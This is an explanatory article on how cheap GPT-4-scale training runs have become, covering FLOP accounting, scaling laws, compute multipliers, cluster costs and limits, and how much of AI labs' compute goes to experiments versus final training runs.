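# Cheap GPT-4-scale training runs and the pace of algorithmic progress in language models

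## What do training runs, scale and algorithmic progress mean?

Algorithmic progress in language models is improvement in training methods or data that lets a developer reach the same performance with less computation. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. To make one, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the function to better predict a huge body of text. A training run is one such job from start to finish.

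GPT-4 is the usual reference point for the size of a training run. OpenAI released it in March 2023 after a run of 90 to 100 days. By December 2025 the largest data centre, a Microsoft site in Atlanta, could do 23 runs of that size in a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. A lab with that much capacity can treat a run of GPT-4's size as an experiment, testing a new design or mix of data and using the result to decide what to try next. Algorithms might then improve faster, and each improvement might even speed up the next, but judging either claim requires knowing what "size" and "improvement" measure.

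### Pretraining, loss and post-training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure changes them slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

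Loss measures a model's error in predicting text. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model that was certain of the right token every time would have a loss of 0, but no model reaches this because text is not fully predictable. A loss of 1.97 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average.

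Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its models. The lab pretrained V4-Pro, the larger of the two, on 33 trillion tokens. It then made separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, first by further training on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

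Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024 most developers spent 100 times as much compute (the amount of calculation) on pretraining as on post-training. New post-training techniques for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, then gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. That figure is based on limited data and varies with the test. Some well-known measurements of progress leave out this large saving. For example, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) deliberately counts only gains in pretraining.

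### Counting the operations

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. For a dense model, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the 6 by counting operations. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six.

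*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives its training compute as 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4's at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 34 times as much.

The figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 is uncertain. OpenAI has not published one, so Epoch AI based its estimate on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI classes such estimates as speculative, meaning that the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. This is a real problem for judging how efficient the original GPT-4 was, but it matters much less if 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is used only as a fixed unit of size.

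Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so its pretraining took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total.

### A scaling law and the compute multiplier

Loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

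L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last term is the loss added by having only D tokens. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law.

The original constants were off, because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted them again:

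L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. With a fixed amount of compute, the lowest loss comes from using about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. (That ratio is best only for the training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects heavy use of a model has reason to make it smaller and train it for longer, since each answer then costs less.)

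If an old method needs 3 units of compute to reach a given loss and a new method needs only 1, the new method's compute multiplier is 3. The table applies the refitted law to three compute budgets, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Compute for the same loss with a multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
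| 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 121 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.946 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 2.0 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4's size) | 408 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.901 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

A lab can use the gain to train a model as good as Chinchilla with a third of the compute, or to reach a loss of 1.946 instead of 1.974 with as much compute as Chinchilla used. Under this law, no model can get its loss below 1.817, and the part of the loss above that minimum shrinks by about 18%. The bottom row is more an illustration than a forecast, because it lies far beyond the models used for the fit.

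Chinchilla is an unusual compute multiplier because its only improvement was a better split between parameters and tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The refitted law gives it a loss of 2.000. At 20 tokens per parameter, about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough to reach that loss. This is half of what the rule of six gives for Gopher, so the multiplier is about 2. Ho and colleagues calculated that the better split reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the period by a factor of two to four, depending on their size.

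*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C / f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Because f need not be the same at every C, a multiplier is incomplete without the size of the run at which it was measured.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that these gains are typically multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes around 2 and rarely around 10. Amodei is in a position to know, but he did not list the cases.

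### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical training compute times all the multipliers a lab has accumulated. If one improvement has a multiplier of 1.5 and another has a multiplier of 2, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is how much the old methods would have needed to do as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses effective compute as a measure of overall AI capability because it puts bigger runs and better methods on one scale.

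Multiplying the gains from separate improvements gives only an approximate total, and possibly a poor one. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time on tiny models, and the product of the separate multipliers was 21.7. The same improvements used together gave a multiplier of only 7.9. Two changes can fix the same weakness, which leaves the second with less to fix. The exact shortfall may not carry over to large runs, but multiplying figures from separate papers will probably give too high a total.

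"Algorithmic" is also slightly misleading, since the multipliers include better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead and suggests that most of the gain may come from data. One use of data that strains the definition is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This gives a multiplier of more than 30 only if the count leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it does not by itself let a lab surpass its best existing model.

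### Two meanings of "GPT-4-scale"

People use "GPT-4-scale" both for a training run with as many operations as GPT-4's and for one that produces a model as capable as GPT-4. In 2023 these were the same thing. Since then, each compute multiplier has reduced the number of operations needed to match GPT-4's capability, so a run can now meet the second definition without meeting the first.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but Epoch AI finds it substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Willison (2026) relays a calculation that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a run that reaches the same score now takes three hours and costs about $73. This 600-fold drop reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods, so it is not a compute multiplier.

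Models' ability is also harder to compare than their training operations, because the result can depend on the test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model newer than V4-Pro, with at most 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens. Its pretraining took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's. It has a lower loss than V4-Pro on DeepSeek's own collection of unseen documents, code and papers, which would put the multiplier above 2. It also scores higher on HumanEval, a programming test, with 79.4 against 76.8. But on SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of facts, it scores 42.3 against V4-Pro's 55.2.

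From here on, "GPT-4-scale" means a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), whatever the resulting model can do. With present methods, such a run produces a model much more capable than the original GPT-4.

### From cheaper runs to faster progress

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it was "typically only feasible to train these large models once". A lab made its choices using much smaller models, then committed its budget to the final training run, which produces the model it releases. The argument that cheap large runs change the pace of progress has four steps, any of which could be wrong.

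1. Runs become cheaper relative to what a lab owns. At GPT-4's size this has plainly happened. But a lab wants to know how a change will behave in its next model, and Epoch AI put the growth of the very largest runs at about fivefold a year in 2025. If the next model grows as fast as the lab's stock of chips, a test at a tenth of that model's size takes the same share of the chips as before.

2. Labs use the room for more tests. They could put the chips into a bigger final run instead, or into serving customers. Amodei writes that companies put the savings from better methods entirely into smarter models, because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them.

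3. More tests lead to more improvements. This holds only if tests are what is scarce. Cotra treats researchers' labour and compute for experiments as two separate inputs to the discovery of multipliers, and a lab that is short of good ideas, or of people to interpret results, gains little from extra chips.

4. The improvements make later runs cheaper or better, and the cycle starts again. Here overlap between improvements eats into the gain, as in the drop from 21.7 to 7.9. There is also the problem that each new multiplier tends to take more work to find than the last. For progress to speed up, and not merely continue, each round has to add more to a lab's capacity for discovery than the growing difficulty takes away.

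## How fast and how cheaply can a GPT-4-scale model be trained today?

With 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a lab can repeat the amount of computation in GPT-4's training in about six days, for roughly $23 million to $45 million. The time comes from a simple formula:

training time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. Labs lose the rest when chips wait for data from one another, repeat calculations to save memory, or sit idle because another machine is slow or broken.

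### From three months to a few days

In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They say OpenAI used about 20,000 A100s, Nvidia's main training chip before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. At the chips' combined peak speed of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the run would have taken 40 days, so utilisation was between 40% and 44%.

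That figure is believable, since Meta got 41% utilisation when it pretrained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. But the figure is only a loose check, because the chip count is second-hand too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives about 25,000 A100s for the same 90 to 100 days, which would put utilisation at 32% to 35%.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. For 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the formula gives a training time of 2.15 × 10²⁵ / (10⁵ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40), or about 543,000 seconds (6.3 days). The chip's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Labs had reached 35% utilisation with 8-bit numbers by mid-2024, which cuts the time to under four days.

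Clusters have become faster since then. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (PC Gamer, 2026) identifies them as Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia rates each at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that rate, they would finish a GPT-4-scale training run in about two and a half days.

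| Cluster | Arithmetic | Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Time for 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 16-bit | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 40–44% | 90–100 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 40% | 6.3 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | 3.6 days |
| 100,000 Grace Blackwells | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40% (assumed) | 2.5 days |

The 40% in the bottom row is a guess that would have been optimistic a year earlier. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Grace Blackwell systems, because the software was immature and the connections inside each rack kept failing. Astra shows that OpenAI got past those problems, but not how efficient the training was.

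### What a run costs

The six-day run uses 100,000 chips for about 151 hours, or roughly 15 million H100-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that costs $23 million to $45 million. The lower price is close to what a chip costs its owner. Patel and Nishball used $1.42 an hour for hardware and operation in their 2025 benchmarks. The higher price leaves room for a rental company's profit.

Patel and Nishball's estimate for Llama 3 405B gives a check on the range. They estimate that pretraining the model on 15 trillion tokens would cost $29.1 million at the owner's price. At about six operations per parameter per token, that run takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.7 times GPT-4's total, so a run of GPT-4's size would cost about $17 million. This is below the range mainly because their benchmark reached 54% utilisation, while Meta's actual run reached 41%. Newer chips should lower the cost further.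 A Grace Blackwell costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100 and has about 2.5 times the peak speed, so each operation is about a third cheaper if utilisation is equal.

These prices cover one successful pretraining run. They leave out failed attempts, the experiments that came before, post-training and the researchers' pay. They also assume that the lab already has a suitable cluster, and the servers for 100,000 H100s cost more than $4 billion. (Electricity matters much less. At the industrial rate that Patel and Nishball used in 2024, six days of power for such a cluster costs about $2 million.)

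For a leading lab, $45 million is now a small sum. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's stock-market filing. A GPT-4-scale run would cost 0.2% to 0.5% of that. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023. One run at today's prices would have taken 5% to 10% of that, and chips were slower and more expensive per operation then. OpenAI is spending on a similar scale to Anthropic, with commitments of about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

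This comparison makes a training run look somewhat more affordable than it is. Most of the bill is not spare money, since it also pays for the chips that serve customers, and a lab that wants extra capacity immediately may have to pay more than $3.00 an hour. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the quarter on compute bought under short-term commitments. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Even at triple the top price, though, a GPT-4-scale run would cost less than 1.5% of the quarter's bill.

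### How many runs fit in a month

Lee used the same kind of calculation to estimate that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month in December 2025. Lee combined two Epoch AI databases, one of AI models, with estimates of GPT-4's training compute and duration, and one of large data centres, with estimates of their computing power. The calculation uses 16-bit speeds to match the way OpenAI trained GPT-4. The Atlanta site could do around 70 runs of that size in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed for GPT-4. At 40% utilisation, 23 runs a month would take roughly 475,000 H100s.

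The main uncertainty is how much hardware the site contains. Epoch AI mostly infers this from a site's power supply, which it estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) expects the true capacity of a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate 80% of the time. For Fairwater Atlanta, that would mean between 18 and 30 runs a month.

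Lee expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre to more than double that figure by the end of 2026, which means at least 46 runs a month. In a June 2026 analysis, Cottier also ranked Colossus 2 as the largest site and expected no meaningfully larger one until the second half of 2027. Lee forecast that another Microsoft site, Fairwater Wisconsin, would be capable of over 225 runs a month at the end of 2027.

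The forecast rise from 23 to 225 runs a month in two years is growth of about 3.1-fold a year. This is in line with the trend, since Cottier found that the record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The trend is uncertain because it rests on ten record-holding sites. When Cottier varied the estimates within their margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. At those rates, 23 runs a month would become about 120 or about 600 in two years. Cottier also expects two other sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, to bring the record back to trend in late 2027 or early 2028. It therefore seems safer to predict that some data centre will reach 225 runs a month around then than to predict that the Wisconsin one will.

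A big lab has more than one site. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the computing power of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025. At 15 million H100-hours per run, this is enough for roughly 50 to 120 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

All of these figures give the number of runs that would fit if the chips did nothing else, but labs also use the same chips to answer users' questions and train much larger models. The real number depends on how each lab divides its chips between experiments and everything else, and it could be far below 23 a month. Nobody outside the labs has a count of the GPT-4-scale runs they actually make. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* looked for large models by going through the recent releases of companies with enough hardware, then searching public benchmark results for any other model that scored as well as the known large ones. This method would miss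 an experiment that a lab ran for a week and then threw away.

### Why one run cannot be made arbitrarily short

According to the formula, a lab could keep halving the training time by doubling the number of chips, until a GPT-4-scale run took an hour. In practice, doubling the chips would stop halving the time well before that, because parts of training have to happen in order.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, built a mathematical model of how far developers can spread training over many chips. A language model learns from one batch of text at a time and must update its parameters before starting the next. Within each batch, the model's layers must also run in order, because each layer needs the output of the one below.

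Suppose a lab trains on 8.2 trillion tokens, about the best amount for a dense model at GPT-4's size, in batches of 16 million tokens. Training then takes about 510,000 updates, one after another. A six-day run allows about one second per update, while a one-hour run allows about 7 milliseconds. In those 7 milliseconds, the data must pass forward and back through every layer, and all the chips must exchange their results. Adding chips doesn't eliminate the time signals take to travel between chips and to move in and out of memory.

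The lab could use larger batches to reduce the number of updates, but this only works up to a point. The optimiser uses each batch to estimate which way to change the parameters, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. Once the estimate is good, adding more text to the batch improves it little. Doubling the batch then no longer halves the number of updates needed, and the lab pays for computation that barely improves the model.

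If the lab keeps the batch the same and adds chips, it runs into the cost of moving data. Suppose it divides the chips into G groups, each with a full copy of a dense model with N parameters, and splits a batch of B tokens evenly among them. For each batch:

arithmetic per group ≈ 6 × N × B / G

numbers each group must receive ≈ 2 × N × (G − 1) / G

Doubling G, say from 100 groups to 200, halves the arithmetic each group does between exchanges, but the communication per group stays close to 2N because every group must still receive the combined change to every parameter. With enough groups, the chips spend most of their time waiting for the network. A lab can also split individual layers across chips, or put different layers on different chips, but these methods add their own communication and delays.

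Published benchmarks can overstate how much adding chips speeds up training. In their 2025 tests, Patel and Nishball went from 576 to 2,304 H100s on Llama 3 405B, and 16-bit utilisation stayed at about 54%. But the batch grew along with the cluster, so each chip had as much work as before, which is called weak scaling. Finishing a fixed job sooner requires strong scaling, where the model and batch stay the same size and only the number of chips increases. Amdahl's law limits that speedup. If 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of chips can make the job more than 100 times faster.

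Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, for a three-month run, data movement starts to reduce utilisation seriously above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and delays make anything above about 10³¹ FLOP impossible with 2024 technology. A GPT-4-scale run is about 500 times smaller than 10²⁸ FLOP, so it can certainly take much less than three months. A few days looks comfortably long enough and an hour doesn't, but it is hard to be more precise because their headline results give the largest run possible in a fixed time, not the shortest time for a run of fixed size.

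Hardware failures waste more chip time when a run uses more chips at once. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that if an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure every 30 minutes and a cluster of a million will have one every 3 minutes. A GPT-4-scale run takes 15 million chip-hours regardless of the number of chips, so it can expect about 300 failures. But the chips in a run work in step, so each failure stops all of them, which means 100,000 chips in a large, fast run and only 10,000 in a smaller, slower one.

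Labs limit the damage from failures by checkpointing, which means saving copies of the model during training. Patel and Nishball describe a 100,000-chip run with two-second updates and a save after every hundredth update. A failure just before a save loses up to 229 chip-days of work. Three hundred failures at half that loss each would waste about 5% of a GPT-4-scale run. Most leading labs have a better method, in which a replacement machine copies the current model from another chip's memory. This cuts the loss to about 4 chip-days per failure, or 0.2% of the run, not counting the time taken to notice the fault and restart. Failures therefore probably add only modestly to the cost of a run this size, and Epoch AI argues that such methods will work beyond a million chips.

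A lab uses a large cluster more efficiently by doing several runs side by side. Patel and Nishball describe a design with four blocks of 24,576 H100s, with fast links inside each block and a seventh of the bandwidth between blocks. A lab could spread one GPT-4-scale run over the whole cluster, finish it in a little over six days, and then start the next. Or it could give each block its own run and finish all four in 26 days. In theory, both approaches complete about the same number of runs per month, but the side-by-side runs avoid the slow links, can use smaller batches, and lose less computing time to each failure.

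The drawback is that a lab which needs one result to design the next test has to wait 26 days for it instead of six. Bigger data centres are therefore more useful to a lab with many separate ideas to try than to one whose ideas depend on each other.

### A shrinking share of the largest run

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that every released model was still at roughly GPT-4's level of training compute. A run of that size was then a lab's main project. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Astra. That is about 44 times GPT-4's total, so a GPT-4-scale run now uses about 2% of the compute of a frontier run. The share may be smaller for the largest runs, because Epoch AI has no estimate for about half of the models it tracks, including many of the newest.

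OpenAI's original cluster took about three months to do one GPT-4 run. In that time, Colossus 2, at 46 runs a month, could do more than 140, but only about three runs of Astra's size. Relative to the largest run of the day, capacity at a single site has therefore grown only about threefold. A lab that wants to test ideas at close to the size of its next model has gained far less than Lee's figures suggest.

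GPT-3 went through the same change earlier. OpenAI trained it in 2020 with about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which was 1.5% of what GPT-4 used two years later. GPT-4's compute is a similar fraction of Astra's. Patel and Nishball (2025) estimated the cost of training GPT-3 again by measuring the training speed of 128 H100s and calculating the cost of training on all 300 billion tokens. The estimate was $218,000 with Nvidia's January 2024 software and $162,000 with the December 2024 version. The chips were the same, so the saving came entirely from better software for running them. This is separate from algorithmic progress, since the number of operations did not change.

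At that price, Anthropic's compute spending for one quarter would pay for about 60,000 GPT-3 training runs, each one three-thousandth the size of Astra's run.

A GPT-4-scale run still counts as a near-frontier experiment, meaning one that uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest current training run. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest runs keep growing at that pace, a GPT-4-scale run will fall below 1% in the spring of 2027. An experiment at 2% of the largest run's compute in September 2027 would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost roughly $85 million to $170 million at present prices.

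## How much of a lab's compute goes to experiments?

Labs use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Research compute here means all the computing used to develop models, excluding the computing that serves customers. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

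| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

### Turning training runs into dollars

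The research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, but the cost of their final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the training compute of each released model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where a company had disclosed too little. They then converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that the models were pretrained on H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15% to 35% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. Across the full ranges, the cost is between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Denain and Wu assumed that any error in price or utilisation would be in the same direction for all the models, so these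 errors do not average out.

Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty because chips work less efficiently when the model spends much of its time generating attempts. The article gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% in its main text but 1% to 10% in its appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive and raise the share of compute that goes to final runs.

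Labs also pay for a model's development some time before they release it. Denain and Wu allowed for a one-quarter lag by matching MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

For OpenAI, even the total is uncertain. It comes from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the bill over four years, the total was $7 billion and final runs took about 7% of it. If the research bill was only $1 billion, the total was $4 billion and final runs took 12%.

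GPT-4.5 was probably the largest of OpenAI's final runs. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. With every input at the top of its range, this one model would have accounted for 24% of the $5 billion. The 9.6% figure could therefore be off by a factor of two or more, but final runs are still unlikely to have made up a majority of the spending.

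### What the rest contains

The "everything else" column is an upper limit on experiment compute. It includes tests of new ideas at every size, but also generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) and training models that OpenAI never releases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

A newer use of a lab's compute is running AI agents that write code for its researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The agents may help researchers run experiments, but running the agents is not itself an experiment.

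Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of the computation performed. Chips sit idle between tests, when jobs fail, and while researchers debug, whereas labs tune final runs to keep the hardware busy. If final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else reached 20%, OpenAI's final runs would account for 17.5% of its operations, compared with 9.6% of its spending.

### Spending since 2024

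OpenAI's spending on running models for customers has grown faster than its spending on research. The 2024 documents put this cost at $1.8 billion, so research took nearly three quarters of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the split was roughly even in 2025. Research spending still rose, to a projected $9 billion.

OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 compute budget. If half of it goes to research again, the research budget is about $25 billion. GPT-6 Astra's training run, which used an estimated 44 times as many operations as GPT-4's, would cost $1 billion to $2 billion at H100 prices, or 4% to 8% of that budget. OpenAI also trained other models during the year, so final runs may well take about the same share as in 2024. The half that goes to research is a guess, but it would have to fall a great deal before final runs took most of the research budget.

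The same estimates give an upper limit on how many GPT-4-scale runs a lab could do. OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Half of that is enough for about 40 runs a month at 15 million H100-hours each, if researchers use it for nothing else. The actual number must be lower, since they also need the chips for smaller tests, synthetic data and final runs.

Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. That means at least $4.4 billion for research and development in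 six months, more than the $4.1 billion that, according to reports collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent on training models in all of 2025. Research also took a larger share than at OpenAI, where it took half in 2025, though the two companies may classify their spending differently.

Anthropic's third-quarter bill was larger than those of the first two quarters combined. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, puts the nine-month total at $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. In April, Kim (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running models. Anthropic's nine-month total plus OpenAI's planned $50 billion already exceeds that forecast, at about $69 billion.

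Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Experiment budgets can grow just as fast if experiments keep the same share of each lab's compute, but probably not for long. The world's AI computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, so the labs' share of it is rising. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. The labs can still take chips from other users, but once they can take no more, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

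Anthropic is planning for more growth. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

### Why not train a bigger model instead?

On a simple view, OpenAI's 2024 budget seems weighted too heavily toward work other than final training runs. Moving $500 million of the $4.5 billion spent on other work to the final runs would have doubled the compute for released models. To match that gain, the last $500 million of other work would have had to produce improvements with a combined compute multiplier of 2. Amodei puts the typical multiplier at about 1.2, so that would take roughly four typical discoveries, or more if their gains overlap.

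The comparison leaves out most of what a lab gets from experiments. A better method helps every later model, while the compute for a final run goes into only one. A more efficient method can also make a model cheaper to serve, whereas a larger model costs more per answer. OpenAI also does experimental runs to prepare for a final run, often called "derisking runs", because a mistake found halfway through a $500 million run would be expensive.

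A lab may also not know how to use a larger training run well. Epoch AI believes this happened with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. The new post-training methods for reasoning were so effective that tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining. But using these methods on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have required more data, and more tests than OpenAI had the time or chips to run. Tests on a larger model are also slower and more expensive, because the model has to work through each practice task many times.

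OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. It used the new methods on a smaller model, and probably spent more in total on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. OpenAI has not confirmed this account. If it is right, tested methods were in short supply in 2025, and a larger final run would not have fixed that.

### Competition with customers

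Chips that are running experiments can't serve customers, and experiments earn no revenue until they lead to a better model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and serving customers took less than $3 billion of compute, so each dollar spent on that compute brought in more than $5 of revenue.

The $5 is an average, and an extra dollar of serving capacity earns much less if all the customers already have what they want. In spring 2026, some customers wanted more than they could get. Kim described heavy users who hit their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working days around peak hours. Even with record investment, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). When compute is this scarce, the cost of an experiment includes the sales that the lab gives up to run it.

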